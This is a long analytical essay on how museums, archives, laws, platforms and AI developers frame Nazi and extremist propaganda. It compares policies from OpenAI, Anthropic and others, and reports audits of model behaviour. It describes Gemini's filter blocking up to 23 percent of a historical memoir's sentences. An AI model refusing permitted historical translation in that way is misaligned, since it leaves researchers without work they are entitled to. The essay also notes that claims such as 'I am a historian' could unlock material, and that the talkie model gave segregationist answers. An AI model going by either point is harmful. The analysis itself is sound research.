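De Rijk caused much of the controversy in February 2018, when he asked in an interview whether the Nazis would have been as successful if their design had been less good. Ruben Vis, secretary of an organisation of Dutch Jewish congregations, called the planned exhibition strange and distasteful. The association of Dutch anti-fascists wanted the city to intervene. Members of the Communist Youth Movement lit candles at the door, with a banner dedicated to "the 293 victims of progressive design".

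The museum invited the young Communists in and told them what it would show and what it would say about the exhibits. They still doubted that visitors would understand the political context, and feared that the far right would treat the exhibition as a pleasant day out. *Nazi design exhibition at Dutch museum braces for protests* (Hickley, 2019) reported that about thirty demonstrators were expected and that they had to stand two streets away for safety. *Dutch Museum Faces Protest Over Exhibition on Nazi Design* (Smithsonian magazine, 2019) reported that activists protested near the entrance on the opening day anyway.

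The museum answered that anyone who wants to say "never again" has to analyse how the Nazis influenced people. That supports holding an exhibition on the subject, but it doesn't show whether this one did the analysis well. Talks with local people achieved more. In April 2019, De Rijk met the initiator of the synagogue's memorial and a relative of one of the murdered Jews, and their conversations led to the window text and a series of lectures in the former synagogue. Hanna Luden, who directs a Dutch centre for information on Israel, called the show a "tightrope act" but thought it fundamentally good to explain how propaganda manipulates people.

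More than 120,000 people had visited the exhibition by the time it closed in March 2020. An early report, Hennop's *Selfies banned at Dutch museum's Nazi design expo*, described sold-out days. Nobody appears to have published a study of what visitors believed before and after, so the young Communists' fear remains untested. The photography ban also removed one of the easier ways to see how people behaved. Since everyone booked a time slot, the museum could have run a test by changing the introductory panel for some slots and asking all visitors the same few questions at the exit.

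### Letting visitors feel the pull

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington took nearly the opposite approach in *State of Deception*, an exhibition on Nazi propaganda that opened in January 2009. JNS's *US Holocaust Museum's traveling exhibit sheds new light on Nazi propaganda* describes a multimedia environment that conveyed the material's insidious allure. History News Network's review, *Nazis' 'Terrible Weapon,' Aimed at Minds and Hearts*, opens with a darkened corridor that led to a 1932 campaign poster showing Hitler's face on a black background, with only his name beneath. Heijdra took the drama out of such objects, but the curators in Washington kept it, presumably because visitors who feel nothing will find it hard to understand why millions of Germans responded.

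The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's exhibition *State of Deception* gave context largely through the order of its four parts. PRINT's *State of Deception*, an article in a graphic design magazine, lists them as propaganda for votes, then persecution, then war and mass murder, and finally "Propaganda on Trial", which covered the removal of Nazi symbols after 1945 and later prosecutions for inciting genocide. A visitor impressed by a poster at the start therefore saw the consequences of the propaganda before leaving. The museum also offered thirty-minute guided tours four days a week, according to its anniversary programme, *The Power of Truth*. The travelling version included first-person interviews alongside the artefacts and film, according to the Bullock Museum's *State of Deception*.

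The explanatory text was attractively presented. *State of Deception* (Lefebvre, 2010), a blog post by an exhibition designer, praises the modernist layouts and the panels cut to fit the length of their text, and says they made her want to read every label. Curators can't assume that visitors will want to read the explanations, and neither could the Munich editors assume it of their readers. But the article in PRINT raises a different "overriding question", which is whether any organisation had ever done a better job of branding. Professional designers notice technique, and admiring a campaign's craft doesn't mean agreeing with its claims. Still, this is one documented case of a visitor who went through a careful exhibition and came out impressed by the Nazis' competence.

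*Der Anti-Nazi*, a booklet of rebuttals that a German Jewish organisation published in 1932, was displayed near the poster. The curator, Steven Luckert, told JTA's *Reporter's Notebook* that the booklet's logic was irrefutable but that it had no impact. That is hard to prove, since nobody knows how many more people would have voted for Hitler without it. The booklet also had a harder task than an annotation does, because its publishers had to find readers while posters hung in the streets, whereas an annotation reaches people who are already looking at the claim. Still, the example suggests that correcting facts is not enough, because the poster made no factual claim that an editor could correct.

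The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Holocaust Education Research and Evaluation* lists a 2011 study of the exhibition *State of Deception*, meant to inform the travelling version. The museum says it undertook each of its studies only to improve its own work, and it warns against drawing conclusions from any one of them. In 2018, the museum's *Celebrating 25 years of impact made possible by our donors* reported that 50 percent of visitors said their visit had changed their thinking. That figure covers the whole museum and does not show what visitors had changed their minds about or whether the change lasted. There is also evidence of demand, since nearly 1.3 million people had seen *State of Deception* by the end of 2011, making it the museum's most popular special exhibition.

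### A guide who asks questions

The Jim Crow Museum at Ferris State University in Michigan relies more on people than on panels to explain its collection. It collects everyday objects that demeaned Black Americans during the era of legal segregation, including games, ashtrays, postcards and fishing lures. David Pilgrim, the sociologist who founded it, called such objects "the most effective and sneaky form of propaganda" in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum interview *David Pilgrim*. Families played with them, so nobody had to be persuaded to read them.

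In *The Garbage Man*, Pilgrim describes keeping the collection at home before the university gave it a room. His small children wandered into the basement and, with no one to explain the objects, treated them as toys. They called two mannequins in Ku Klux Klan robes "daddy's dolls" and played with target games that had Black people as the targets. In the Jim Crow Museum's early years, a trained facilitator accompanied every tour, staff encouraged visitors to watch a documentary first, and children rarely entered. According to a later brochure, the museum admitted children under twelve if an adult came with them.

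In the Jim Crow Museum's *Objects of Intolerance Can Be Used to Teach Tolerance* (2007), Pilgrim describes adapting Visual Thinking Strategies, a technique from art teaching. The guide holds up an object, asks what people see, and repeats each answer so that the speaker feels understood. The guide then asks what makes them say that, where a value might have come from, and whether somebody else could see the object differently. When visitors saw a matchbook with a grotesque caricature of a Black child, someone would often answer "a cute little boy". Pilgrim wanted to shout, but came to think that beating people down intellectually makes them unlikely to learn anything. Other visitors sometimes object to such an answer, and the speaker may then reconsider.

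He rejects the technique's premise that no interpretation is better than another, and admits that after a few rounds of questions he usually "bursts" and starts lecturing. But he also told Antique Trader's *Hateful Things* that the museum doesn't really tell people an object is racist. Unlike the teacher in the filmed Frankfurt lesson on *Mein Kampf*, he expects the disappointing answer and has a next question ready. He cites years of experience as evidence that the method works. No published evaluation appears to compare visitors before and after a tour, or guided visitors with unguided ones.

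The museum has since changed its emphasis. It closed its old space in November 2025 and scheduled a much larger building to open on 30 September 2026. In a video quoted in WYBR's *Ferris' Jim Crow Museum announces fall grand opening date*, Pilgrim said that the museum would focus less on the hateful objects and more on people who pushed back against them. He repeated the point in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Ferris State University in Michigan Expands Its Jim Crow Museum* (2026). The new building cost $22 million and houses more than 30,000 artefacts, according to Building Design+Construction's *The new Jim Crow Museum holds the largest collection of its kind* (2026). One facilitator could lead a conversation in the original 500-square-foot room, but the museum will have to rely more on its displays to guide discussion in the new 7,500-square-foot gallery.

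### Reserved films

German institutions apply a mixed rule to about forty Nazi-era feature films and documentaries known as *Vorbehaltsfilme*, or reserved films. The most notorious is *Jud Süß* (1940), an antisemitic costume drama that Heinrich Himmler ordered the SS and police to watch. After the war the Allies banned hundreds of German films, most of which later returned to circulation. The Friedrich Wilhelm Murnau Foundation, which preserves old German cinema, looks after about 80 percent of those still restricted, according to Wikipedia's *Friedrich Wilhelm Murnau Foundation*. The foundation's chairman, Ernst Szebedits, said in the Goethe-Institut's *50th anniversary of the Murnau Foundation* that it took over a stock of films that had belonged to the media company Bertelsmann and was still subject to Allied rules.

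A cinema or school that wants to show one of these films applies to the foundation, which holds the rights and permits only scholarly use and political education. The organiser has to provide a knowledgeable speaker, who introduces the film and leads a discussion after it. Nobody vets the audience, so a neo-Nazi can buy a ticket, but he has to sit through the introduction to see the film with others and may hear them criticise it afterwards.

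But the rule only covers screenings the foundation knows about. Anyone can find copies of *Jud Süß* online or order a disc from abroad, and watch it at home with no introduction. Someone in the cinema can also leave before the discussion. And because the foundation's control rests on copyright, it will expire, as Bavaria's control of *Mein Kampf* did.

### Registration at Jihadology

Aaron Zelin, an American researcher, started the website Jihadology in 2010 as an archive of primary sources from jihadist groups, including videos, speeches and magazines. Scholars and journalists valued having them in one stable place. The groups' supporters, whose accounts the large platforms kept deleting, may have valued this too. In April 2019 Zelin relaunched the site with help from Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that advises technology companies. After that, users had to register to see the most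 sensitive material, with an email address from a university or research institute, a government, a news organisation or a humanitarian group.

Zelin chooses which material to restrict, and users need a qualifying email address to see it. This system is cheap to run and needs no committee to judge each request. But an email address only shows where somebody works or studies. A student who sympathises with Islamic State can get access, while a careful freelance researcher may not. Registered users can also copy what they download, and supporters still circulate the same videos through other channels. The barrier mainly makes the videos less convenient to find. A curious teenager can no longer follow a search result to a well-organised library of execution videos, but could still find some of them elsewhere.

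### Exemptions in New Zealand

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He had put a manifesto online and, minutes before the attack, sent it to the prime minister's office and other recipients. Eight days later David Shanks, New Zealand's chief censor, classified the document as objectionable, which made it a crime to possess or distribute it. Shanks distinguished it from hateful speech that is legal, because he judged that the gunman had written it to inspire more murders.

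Researchers and journalists can apply to the censor's office for an exemption. They have to say who they are and why they need the document, and an official decides whether that purpose justifies holding a copy. This check is more thorough than Jihadology's because a person considers the applicant's reason as well as their affiliation. Breaking a ban can lead to prison. A court sentenced one Christchurch man to 21 months for distributing the video of the attack, which the censor had banned separately.

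New Zealand's ban applies only within the country. Copies of the manifesto spread worldwide within hours, and sympathisers translated it into several languages and sold printed versions in Ukraine. The man who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 had copied much of it into his own document. New Zealand could not have prevented that, but the case shows why its censor worried about this text more than historians worry about *Mein Kampf*. The manifesto was short and recent, and other attackers were treating it as a template.

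An exemption determines who may possess a text but doesn't explain it. A researcher who obtains an exemption receives the text without annotation, on the assumption that someone with a good reason to read it already knows how to interpret it.

### Models that talk like 1930

Some researchers now train language models only on old texts. Historians hope to use a model trained on nothing later than 1913 to explore what people of the time took for granted, although it also reproduces their prejudices. A modern model cannot discuss 1913 without hindsight, because its training texts cover the Second World War.

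In late 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich, including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, described a family of such models with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. They warned that the models would reproduce the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of their sources. They considered this essential because historians need to understand how people expressed such views and came to find them normal. They said they were developing a system to give researchers access for scholarly purposes while preventing misuse. As in an archive, the developers would leave the content unaltered and screen the people who use it.

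In 2026, the team behind talkie, a model trained on English texts from before 1931, released it openly with a public chat page. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, by Polay and Jack, doctoral students in history, and Farr, a doctoral student in computer science, criticised the release that July. When the three asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered that it would not and that the races should be kept separate.

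The critics object less to the presence of such views than to the claim that they represent 1930. The developers list books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law as their sources, which leaves out letters, diaries and everything in other languages. Black parents in 1930 had opinions about Black teachers too, but few of those opinions were printed, and libraries have digitised only some of those that were. The critics have to infer how narrow the collection is because the developers haven't published it. Farr says she raised the problem with two of the developers five months before the release, and they treated it as outside their current scope.

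After releasing talkie, the developers added a second model that checks the conversation. It covers a suspect answer with a notice that the content may be inappropriate and a button marked "Show it anyway". A later section covers experiments on whether such warnings have any effect. Polay and colleagues complain that the notice gives the wrong information. They would instead tell the user that the answer is incomplete and, at best, comes from a narrow part of the past, which would be a short but real annotation. People who download talkie and run it on their own computers see no notice at all, because that version has no filter.

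A warning also cannot make talkie's sentence about the professor source material in the sense used here, because nobody in 1930 wrote it. It is a new sentence in an old style, so a curator would have no author or date to put on its label. A historian can study it as a sign of what talkie's training texts have in common, but cannot cite it as something a person of the time believed. That makes the Zurich plan more sensible for this kind of model than for a pamphlet in a library, because a specialist is more likely to know the difference between generated text and a historical source.

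### Framing is easier to copy than checking

A chatbot can imitate some of these practices well and others hardly at all.

| Practice | What a chatbot can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laying flags flat, showing films on small screens | Describe a poster, or give an extract before the whole text | Any say in how the user displays the result |
| Placing victims beside the propaganda | Quote a named witness in the same answer | A guarantee that the witness said it, unless the model consults a source |
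| A guide's questions | Ask a pupil what a passage is trying to do before explaining it | Other visitors who might object first |
| A ban on photographs | Nothing comparable | Control over copying |
| An introduction and a discussion | Begin with an introduction and offer to discuss the text | A reader who has to stay for either |
| Registration or an exemption | Ask who the user is and what the text is for | Proof, and an official who can refuse |

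The museum's method is easier because it doesn't require knowing who the visitor is. A model can show a teacher, a sympathiser and a bored teenager the same facts about a leaflet's author, targets and falsehoods. Checking a person requires information from outside the conversation, because if a model releases a text to anyone who types "I am a historian", users will learn to type that. In New Zealand, by contrast, an applicant gives a name to an official who can follow it up.

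Developers could verify researchers' identities themselves before opening an account, or let a university vouch for its staff, and give those accounts full access to material that other users would receive only in part. People would then decide who gets access before any conversation started, as they do at Jihadology. This would help an archivist who needs an exact transcription without notes, but it would exclude some of the people who benefit most from a chatbot, such as a schoolteacher with a private account or a local historian with no institution. Developers also cannot enforce these checks on a model that users have already downloaded.

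Framing that is easy to produce can also be poor. *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects essays from a workshop of Holocaust scholars and specialists in digital collections. In one essay, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports from its earlier research that models often get well-documented events right but leave out important details and tend to produce redemptive endings. The group calls the result "history as vibe" and gives examples such as the stock phrase "humanity's darkest chapter" and tidy lessons about resilience. A model could add sentences like these to any Nazi leaflet without telling the reader anything about that leaflet.

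A model can avoid some of this by quoting less and sending people to a museum's own pages, as it can with the free edition of *Mein Kampf*. In another of the essays, Robert Ehrenreich, of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and Michael Haley Goldman report that visits from ChatGPT to the museum's online encyclopedia rose steeply in the first nine months of 2025. Over roughly the same period, almost 80 percent of arts and cultural organisations got fewer visitors from ordinary searches. The museum can count the people who follow a chatbot's link, but not those who see the link and don't follow it because the summary was enough.

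## What laws, platforms and AI companies require in writing

A museum in Germany that displays a Nazi poster relies on a legal exemption, while a teacher who uploads an old newsreel to YouTube relies on an exception in the company's own rules. Legal exemptions mostly depend on why someone distributes the material. Companies can rarely find out a user's reason, so they tend to look for criticism or explanation alongside the hateful words.

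### Two laws that turn on purpose

Section 86 of the German criminal code makes it a crime to distribute the propaganda of banned parties and organisations, or propaganda meant to continue the work of a former Nazi organisation. Offenders face a fine or up to three years in prison. But the section exempts material that serves civic education, the defence of the constitution, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. German lawyers call this exemption the social adequacy clause. *Unconstitutional publications*, a German Customs guide for private individuals, includes a shorter version of this list as exceptions to the ban on exporting Nazi propaganda for distribution.

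The clause does not require notes or a label. A historian may send a colleague an unannotated scan of a leaflet for research. A neo-Nazi publisher gains no protection by adding an admiring preface. Critical commentary still helps a defendant, because it is evidence of purpose. Courts can also find such evidence in the object itself. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of a mail-order dealer who sold badges with crossed-out swastikas, because the badges clearly opposed Nazism.

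Section 130, on incitement to hatred, is the more important provision for *Mein Kampf*, because the 1979 ruling had excluded unaltered copies of the book from section 86. Section 130 punishes, among other things, distributing content that incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, and legislators applied the same list of exempt purposes to that offence. The Munich editors could therefore have argued in court that their edition served research and teaching, which would have been much harder for the publisher of a bare reprint to argue.

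The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lets an authority in any member state order a hosting service, such as a social network or a file-sharing site, to remove terrorist content within one hour. The definition covers material that incites or solicits terrorist offences, recruits for a terrorist group, threatens an attack, or gives instruction in weapons or methods for carrying one out. Incitement includes glorifying past attacks in a way that creates a danger of new ones.

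Article 1(3) excludes material disseminated for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. An assessment must determine the "true purpose" of the dissemination, so a video's title or an opening disclaimer cannot settle whether the video is excluded. Officials may consider the material's wording, the circumstances in which it was shared, and the harm it could do.

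*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes both honest and dishonest uses of such content. One official described a video that would clearly have counted as terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching. Other officials knew of outlets that belong to terrorist organisations and exist to spread their propaganda, and some interviewees had seen people disguise such material as journalism or education to avoid removal.

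The 62 practitioners and experts FRA interviewed generally reported limited experience with Article 1(3), partly because small teams concentrate on propaganda that comes straight from terrorist groups. One official said of educational platforms, "we don't touch them, if we know them". That saves time and will rarely harm a well-known university, but a teacher with a personal account has no such reputation. One interviewee feared that scholars of terrorism might have material removed because of their names or the language they write in.

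Much historical propaganda is hateful but is not terrorist content. A Nazi schoolbook teaches contempt for Jews, but it does not recruit for a present-day terrorist group or call for an attack. Rules against terrorist content are more likely to cover the Christchurch manifesto.

### Whether a chatbot's answer counts as distribution

Legislators wrote both laws with people who spread copies in mind. The EU regulation excludes email and private messaging, and covers only material available to a potentially unlimited number of people on services that store what users supply. A chatbot's reply to one person doesn't fit that definition well, but the regulation does cover the reply if the user posts it on a public site.

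Under the regulation, material behind a login still counts as public unless a person decides whom to admit. On that wording, an archive would be disseminating to the public if its software only checked email addresses, but not if its staff approved each applicant.

German law is less settled on this point. Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) defines "content" to include material that somebody transmits without storing it, so a chatbot's answer could qualify. But the code punishes only intentional conduct unless it expressly provides otherwise, and it has no rule on whose intention matters when software composes the answer. The code also applies to some conduct abroad, so a German citizen who uses a foreign server to make Nazi propaganda available to the public in Germany can face prosecution at home.

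### YouTube wants the context inside the video

YouTube bans hate speech but makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. The uploader has to supply context, which can mean condemning the hateful speech, refuting it, including opposing views or satirising it. For educational videos, YouTube requires this context in the images or sound and warns that a title or description may not be enough. Viewers who see the video on another site, without its description, then still get the context.

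YouTube's rule suits documentaries better than archives, because documentaries already have a narrator. A teacher who uploads an unedited speech by a Nazi leader normally explains it in the classroom, where YouTube's reviewers can't hear the explanation. To be safe, the teacher would have to record an introduction or talk over the film, which would leave other teachers without an unedited copy to explain in their own way.

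On 5 June 2019, YouTube announced a stricter policy. It would remove videos that called one group superior in order to justify discrimination, including videos that promoted or glorified Nazi ideology. It would also remove videos that denied well-documented events such as the Holocaust. YouTube said that context mattered and that videos condemning or exposing hate could stay up.

History teachers began losing material almost at once. YouTube banned the channel of Scott Allsop, a British teacher in Romania who ran a website that other history teachers used. Allsop believed it was banned for clips about Nazi policy that included speeches by Nazi leaders. Richard Jones-Nerzic, another British history teacher, had uploaded extracts from old documentaries about the rise of Nazism. YouTube removed some of them and put warnings on others.

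YouTube restored Allsop's channel after he protested, which suggests that the channel had complied with the rules. So the company removed educational material while a written exception for education was in force. The exception could help Allsop only once somebody considered who had collected the clips and why.

### A quotation attributed to Goebbels

In October 2020 a Facebook user reposted a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. According to the quotation, arguments should appeal to emotions and instincts rather than to intellectuals, and truth matters less than tactics. The post had no comment, picture or Nazi symbol. Facebook removed it under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations.

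The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews the company's moderation decisions, and said the post was meant to compare Donald Trump's presidency with what the quotation described. Friends' comments under the post supported this explanation. In January 2021 the Board overturned the removal, finding that the quotation did not support Nazi ideology or the regime's acts of hatred and violence.

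In internal guidance, Facebook told moderators to treat any quotation from a designated dangerous person as support unless the user added something to make another intention clear. It left this out of the public version of the policy, so users could break a rule they had no way of knowing. The Oversight Board asked the company to explain its terms and give examples. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since stated publicly that users may report on, neutrally discuss or condemn dangerous organisations, but must make their intention clear, and that it removes ambiguous posts by default.

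The Board could use the friends' comments as context, but people who later read a model's answer in a screenshot have nothing similar, so any framing needs to be in the answer.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec allows

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, contains the most detailed rules of this kind. The wording discussed here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes cover topics such as teenagers, false premises in users' questions and models' descriptions of their own abilities. None mentions hateful content, but both revisions also included small edits that the notes don't list.

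The document forbids hateful content aimed at groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. But models may refer to or depict such content "from an objective point of view" when it is "properly contextualized" for critical, analytical or educational use, as long as the answer does not endorse or legitimise it. A separate rule forbids praising, endorsing or giving practical help to violent extremism, but allows critical or factual discussion of it in news, history and education.

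OpenAI doesn't define "properly contextualized", so readers have to infer much of its meaning from the examples. In one, a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer introduces a three-word antisemitic slogan as propaganda, attributes it to a 1930s leaflet, and explains how it dehumanises people.

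The rejected answer contains the same slogan, with a note that it comes from historical materials of the 1930s and was common at the time. OpenAI objects that this answer lacks context and critical framing. A date and a remark on popularity are therefore not enough, so the one-line label that the teacher might have received with a passage from a Nazi school reader would also fall short. Calling the slogan common also risks making it seem normal.

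The approved answer is also weak by an editor's standards. It does not give the leaflet's title, place or archive, so a historian could not check the quotation. Nothing in the example shows that the model consulted an archive.

Adding context does not make newly written propaganda acceptable to OpenAI. When a user requests a pamphlet to persuade young people to join Islamic State, the company rejects an answer that condemns the group and then supplies the pamphlet, because the content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer". The approved answer explains how such pamphlets work and how families and schools can counter them.

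OpenAI puts its rules on hateful and extremist content at the "root" level, its highest, so neither users nor businesses building on its models can override them. For example, an archive that built a research tool on an OpenAI model could not turn off the requirement for context by vouching for its readers. OpenAI itself can, however, relax the rule on erotica and gore for particular products.

A user's stated purpose matters less here than in the two laws. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions where a request is ambiguous, and its rules on illicit behaviour forbid them to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Restricted and sensitive material has no "good cause" exception, so a user who claims to be a researcher still cannot get new disallowed text. Anyone may have the approved quotation with its explanation, without making such a claim. An openly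 declared harmful purpose can still count against a user. If somebody seems vulnerable to radicalisation, the model should explain, without lecturing, that the ideology is harmful and widely discredited.

The rules for teenagers add little specifically about hateful texts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists higher-risk subjects for users aged 13 to 17, such as self-harm, sexualised roleplay, graphic content and dangerous activities, but not hateful or extremist material. A model following the list might therefore take more care over photographs of a massacre than over the propaganda that preceded it. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it plans to apply the teen protections and let adults verify their age.

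Where local law requires a company to withhold information, OpenAI wants each answer to state what kind is missing and why. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study of requests for political material, found that some refusals by AI models were very short and gave no reason, while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons.

All of this describes intended behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the document is partly a target that its models do not yet meet perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely models follow such documents and found significant gaps. Later audits show how models respond to historical and hateful texts in practice.

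### When the user supplies the text

OpenAI's transformation exception allows a model to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, reformat or correct otherwise disallowed material that the user has supplied. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text can do little more harm with it once a model has transformed it. Simpler tools can also do much of this work, which has many legitimate uses. OpenAI names content moderation and annotation as examples.

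Under the exception, a model may draw only on the text the user has provided. It may not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts, or use a title, reference or web address to fetch disallowed content. If a user names a disallowed speech instead of pasting it into the conversation, the model therefore may not fetch the text, even when anyone could find it in seconds.

OpenAI's ban on inferring missing parts of disallowed content suits weapons instructions, where the missing step might be the dangerous one, but it is awkward for historical work. When a leaflet is torn or stained, an archivist usually wants a suggested reading in square brackets. OpenAI doesn't say whether restoring a few letters would break the rule. A careful model could mark the damage and leave the space empty, but the archivist would then have to restore the text.

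It is also unclear whether the exception covers hateful content. OpenAI applies it to "restricted" material, such as hazardous information and private data, and to "sensitive" material, such as erotica and gore, and adds that it overrides no other policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an outside summary of the February 2025 version, also includes erotica and gore in the sensitive category and lists the rules on extremism and hatred separately. On that reading, the exception would not cover a hateful chapter.

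The wider reading has better support. OpenAI sorts disallowed content into three categories. The strictest, "prohibited", covers only sexual content involving minors, and it is the only category for which OpenAI rules out transformations altogether. Hateful content must fall into one of the three, and in the October 2025 text its rules follow the heading on sensitive content. OpenAI also justified the exception partly by moderation, and moderators spend much of their time on hateful posts, so it would be odd for the exception to leave those posts out. OpenAI could settle the question by including an example of a translated hateful leaflet.

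### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies more on judgement. Its usage policy forbids using Claude to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism and hateful behaviour, but does not specify how Claude should quote other people's hateful texts. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which does not include quoting propaganda. For most other requests, Claude is supposed to weigh benefits against harms, taking into account whether the information is freely available, and to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message.

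Under that approach, Claude gives weight to a user's stated reason even when it can't verify it, because the reason makes an innocent explanation more likely and a user who lies takes on some of the responsibility. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid needless caveats and moralising. A model following that advice would annotate a false claim in a leaflet but wouldn't add a paragraph telling a historian that Nazism was wrong. Businesses that build on Claude can change many of its defaults for legitimate reasons, so an archive would have a better case for transcriptions without notes than it would under OpenAI's root-level rules.

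Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans hate speech and the facilitation of violent extremism. The company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, the same four that Google's YouTube recognises. Under its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google also considers such uses when judging an answer. But it has not adopted YouTube's instruction about where the context must appear, and it has published nothing like OpenAI's pair of approved and rejected quotations.

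xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 is brief and mostly tells users to obey the law and do no harm. It includes no specific rule on quoting hateful documents. Meta's published policy for its downloadable Llama models bans using them to promote violence or terrorism, but it too has no rule on annotating historical propaganda.

In August 2025, Reuters revealed a longer internal rulebook for Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. OpenAI's rules would forbid that paragraph as new hateful content, even with a disclaimer. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising it.

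| Company | Hateful source material | Context required | Whether stated purpose counts | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed for critical, analytical or educational use, without endorsement | Yes, and a date alone is too little | Little, though declared harmful intent counts against the user | Extra safeguards for ages 13 to 17, with hateful texts not named |
| Anthropic | No specific rule on quoting, but a ban on promoting hatred | Left to judgement | Yes, even if unverified | Consumer app is for adults only |
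| Google | Exceptions possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons | No particular form | The use is one factor | Additional safeguards for teenagers |
| xAI | No specific rule on quoting | None stated | Not addressed | Minimum age of 13, with a parent's permission under 18 |
| Meta | No specific rule on quoting, but a ban on promoting violence or terrorism | None stated | Not addressed | Standard modelled on PG-13 film ratings, announced in October 2025 |

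Gaps in these rules can lead to either kind of mistake. If no rule covers quotation, a cautious model may refuse a historian's request and a permissive one may provide the text without annotation, and neither would clearly violate its developer's rules.

### One chapter, requested twice

Suppose a user asks for the whole of "Volk und Rasse" ("Nation and Race"), the chapter of *Mein Kampf* that sets out Hitler's racial doctrine. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should not reproduce the chapter without annotation. This also holds for an English translation or a version in cipher, since OpenAI treats both like the original. The exception for transforming text that the user supplies doesn't apply, because this user has supplied only a title.

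A full chapter with thorough notes is harder to rule out. OpenAI sets no maximum length for a depiction of hateful content, but the quotation it approves is three words long. A particular translation may also still be under copyright. A short annotated excerpt with a link to the free Munich edition would comply with every rule.

The historian then finds the German chapter online, uploads it and asks for an English translation. If the transformation exception covers hateful content, the model should translate the whole chapter and need not add notes. If it doesn't, the rule on hateful content applies, and the model could still translate the chapter for a critical or educational use but would have to frame it. The historian can get a translation either way, so the unclear wording matters most when the historian asks for one without comments.

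OpenAI's reason for the exception is only partly convincing here. The user had the German file, but an English version is far more useful to someone who can't read German. OpenAI's point about other tools is stronger, because free services would translate this chapter in minutes. A capable model would add much more if the propaganda were in a language that those services translate badly.

Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would probably also lean towards translating the uploaded file, because the book is widely available, and might add notes where they seemed useful. Under Google's policy, an educational purpose would count in the user's favour, but uploading the file would not be decisive.

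German law matters only once the user shares the translation, because reading it at home is not distribution. A teacher who gives it to a history class can rely on the exemption for teaching, even if the file has no notes and the teacher explains the chapter aloud. A sympathiser who posts the same file on a public channel to win supporters can't rely on that exemption and could face prosecution for incitement to hatred.

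## Audits of how AI models handle historical and hateful texts

A request that complies with every written rule can still fail, because the model may decline it or a separate filter may block the incoming or outgoing message. Outside researchers have audited both systems. Most of the models in these audits date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the audits are better evidence of how requests fail than of how often they fail today.

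### A prisoner's memoir

Osman Agha, an Ottoman subject who spent eleven years as a prisoner of war in Austria, finished his memoirs in 1724. Tekgürler asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the manuscript into English one sentence at a time. Gemini left 208 of 755 Ottoman sentences untranslated. Because models sometimes fail for no clear reason, Tekgürler sent those sentences again, and Gemini still left 174 untranslated, or 23 percent of the total.

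When Tekgürler repeated the experiment with a published German translation, 327 of 1,699 sentences, or 19 percent, stayed blocked after two attempts. The scarcity of digital resources for Ottoman Turkish, an extinct language, therefore doesn't fully explain the failures. Sentences that the filter rated as sexual clustered where Osman describes his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman, and those it rated as dangerous clustered around his capture and escape. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14 to 23 percent, but the counts in the body support a range of 19 to 23 percent. The upper figure is the Ottoman result, and no result in the body comes to 14 percent.

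Google's filter rated each sentence in four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, and dangerous content, such as instructions for harmful activities. It scored both the probability and the severity of harm in each category, and a high rating in one was enough to block a sentence. Harassment was a factor in 130 of the 174 blocked Ottoman sentences, and hate speech was never the only reason for a block. In the German version, the largest group of blocked sentences, 110, were blocked only for sexually explicit content.

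Only one Ottoman sentence set off all four categories. In it, a captor beats Osman, then has him taken to a blacksmith's workshop and shackled. The Ottoman word for the workshop is *kerhâne*, which means only "brothel" in modern Turkish, and Tekgürler thinks this explains the sexual rating. The adjustable filter had blocked the sentence, but with the filter switched off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

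Other blocked sentences came from people describing wrongdoing. In one, a speaker accuses a man of violating a young woman who now fears she is pregnant. In another, Austrian officers shoot some of their own soldiers to stop them robbing and murdering Muslims. Even with the filter off, Gemini would not translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says she was sexually assaulted, though a court hearing such a case would need the translation.

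Someone who pastes in one sentence will notice that no translation came back. A historian who runs a program over a whole manuscript may not, because programmers often write such code to skip errors and continue. The output then reads like a complete translation, but the violent sentences are missing. If the program printed "sentence not translated" in place of each one, the historian would at least know where to look.

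Osman's memoir calls people infidels, but it is a victim's testimony, not propaganda. Tekgürler's results show that the filter suppressed it, but they are only indirect evidence of how the filter would have handled a Nazi leaflet. The results also come from one manuscript and one model, which Google has long since replaced.

### Repeating an encyclopedia

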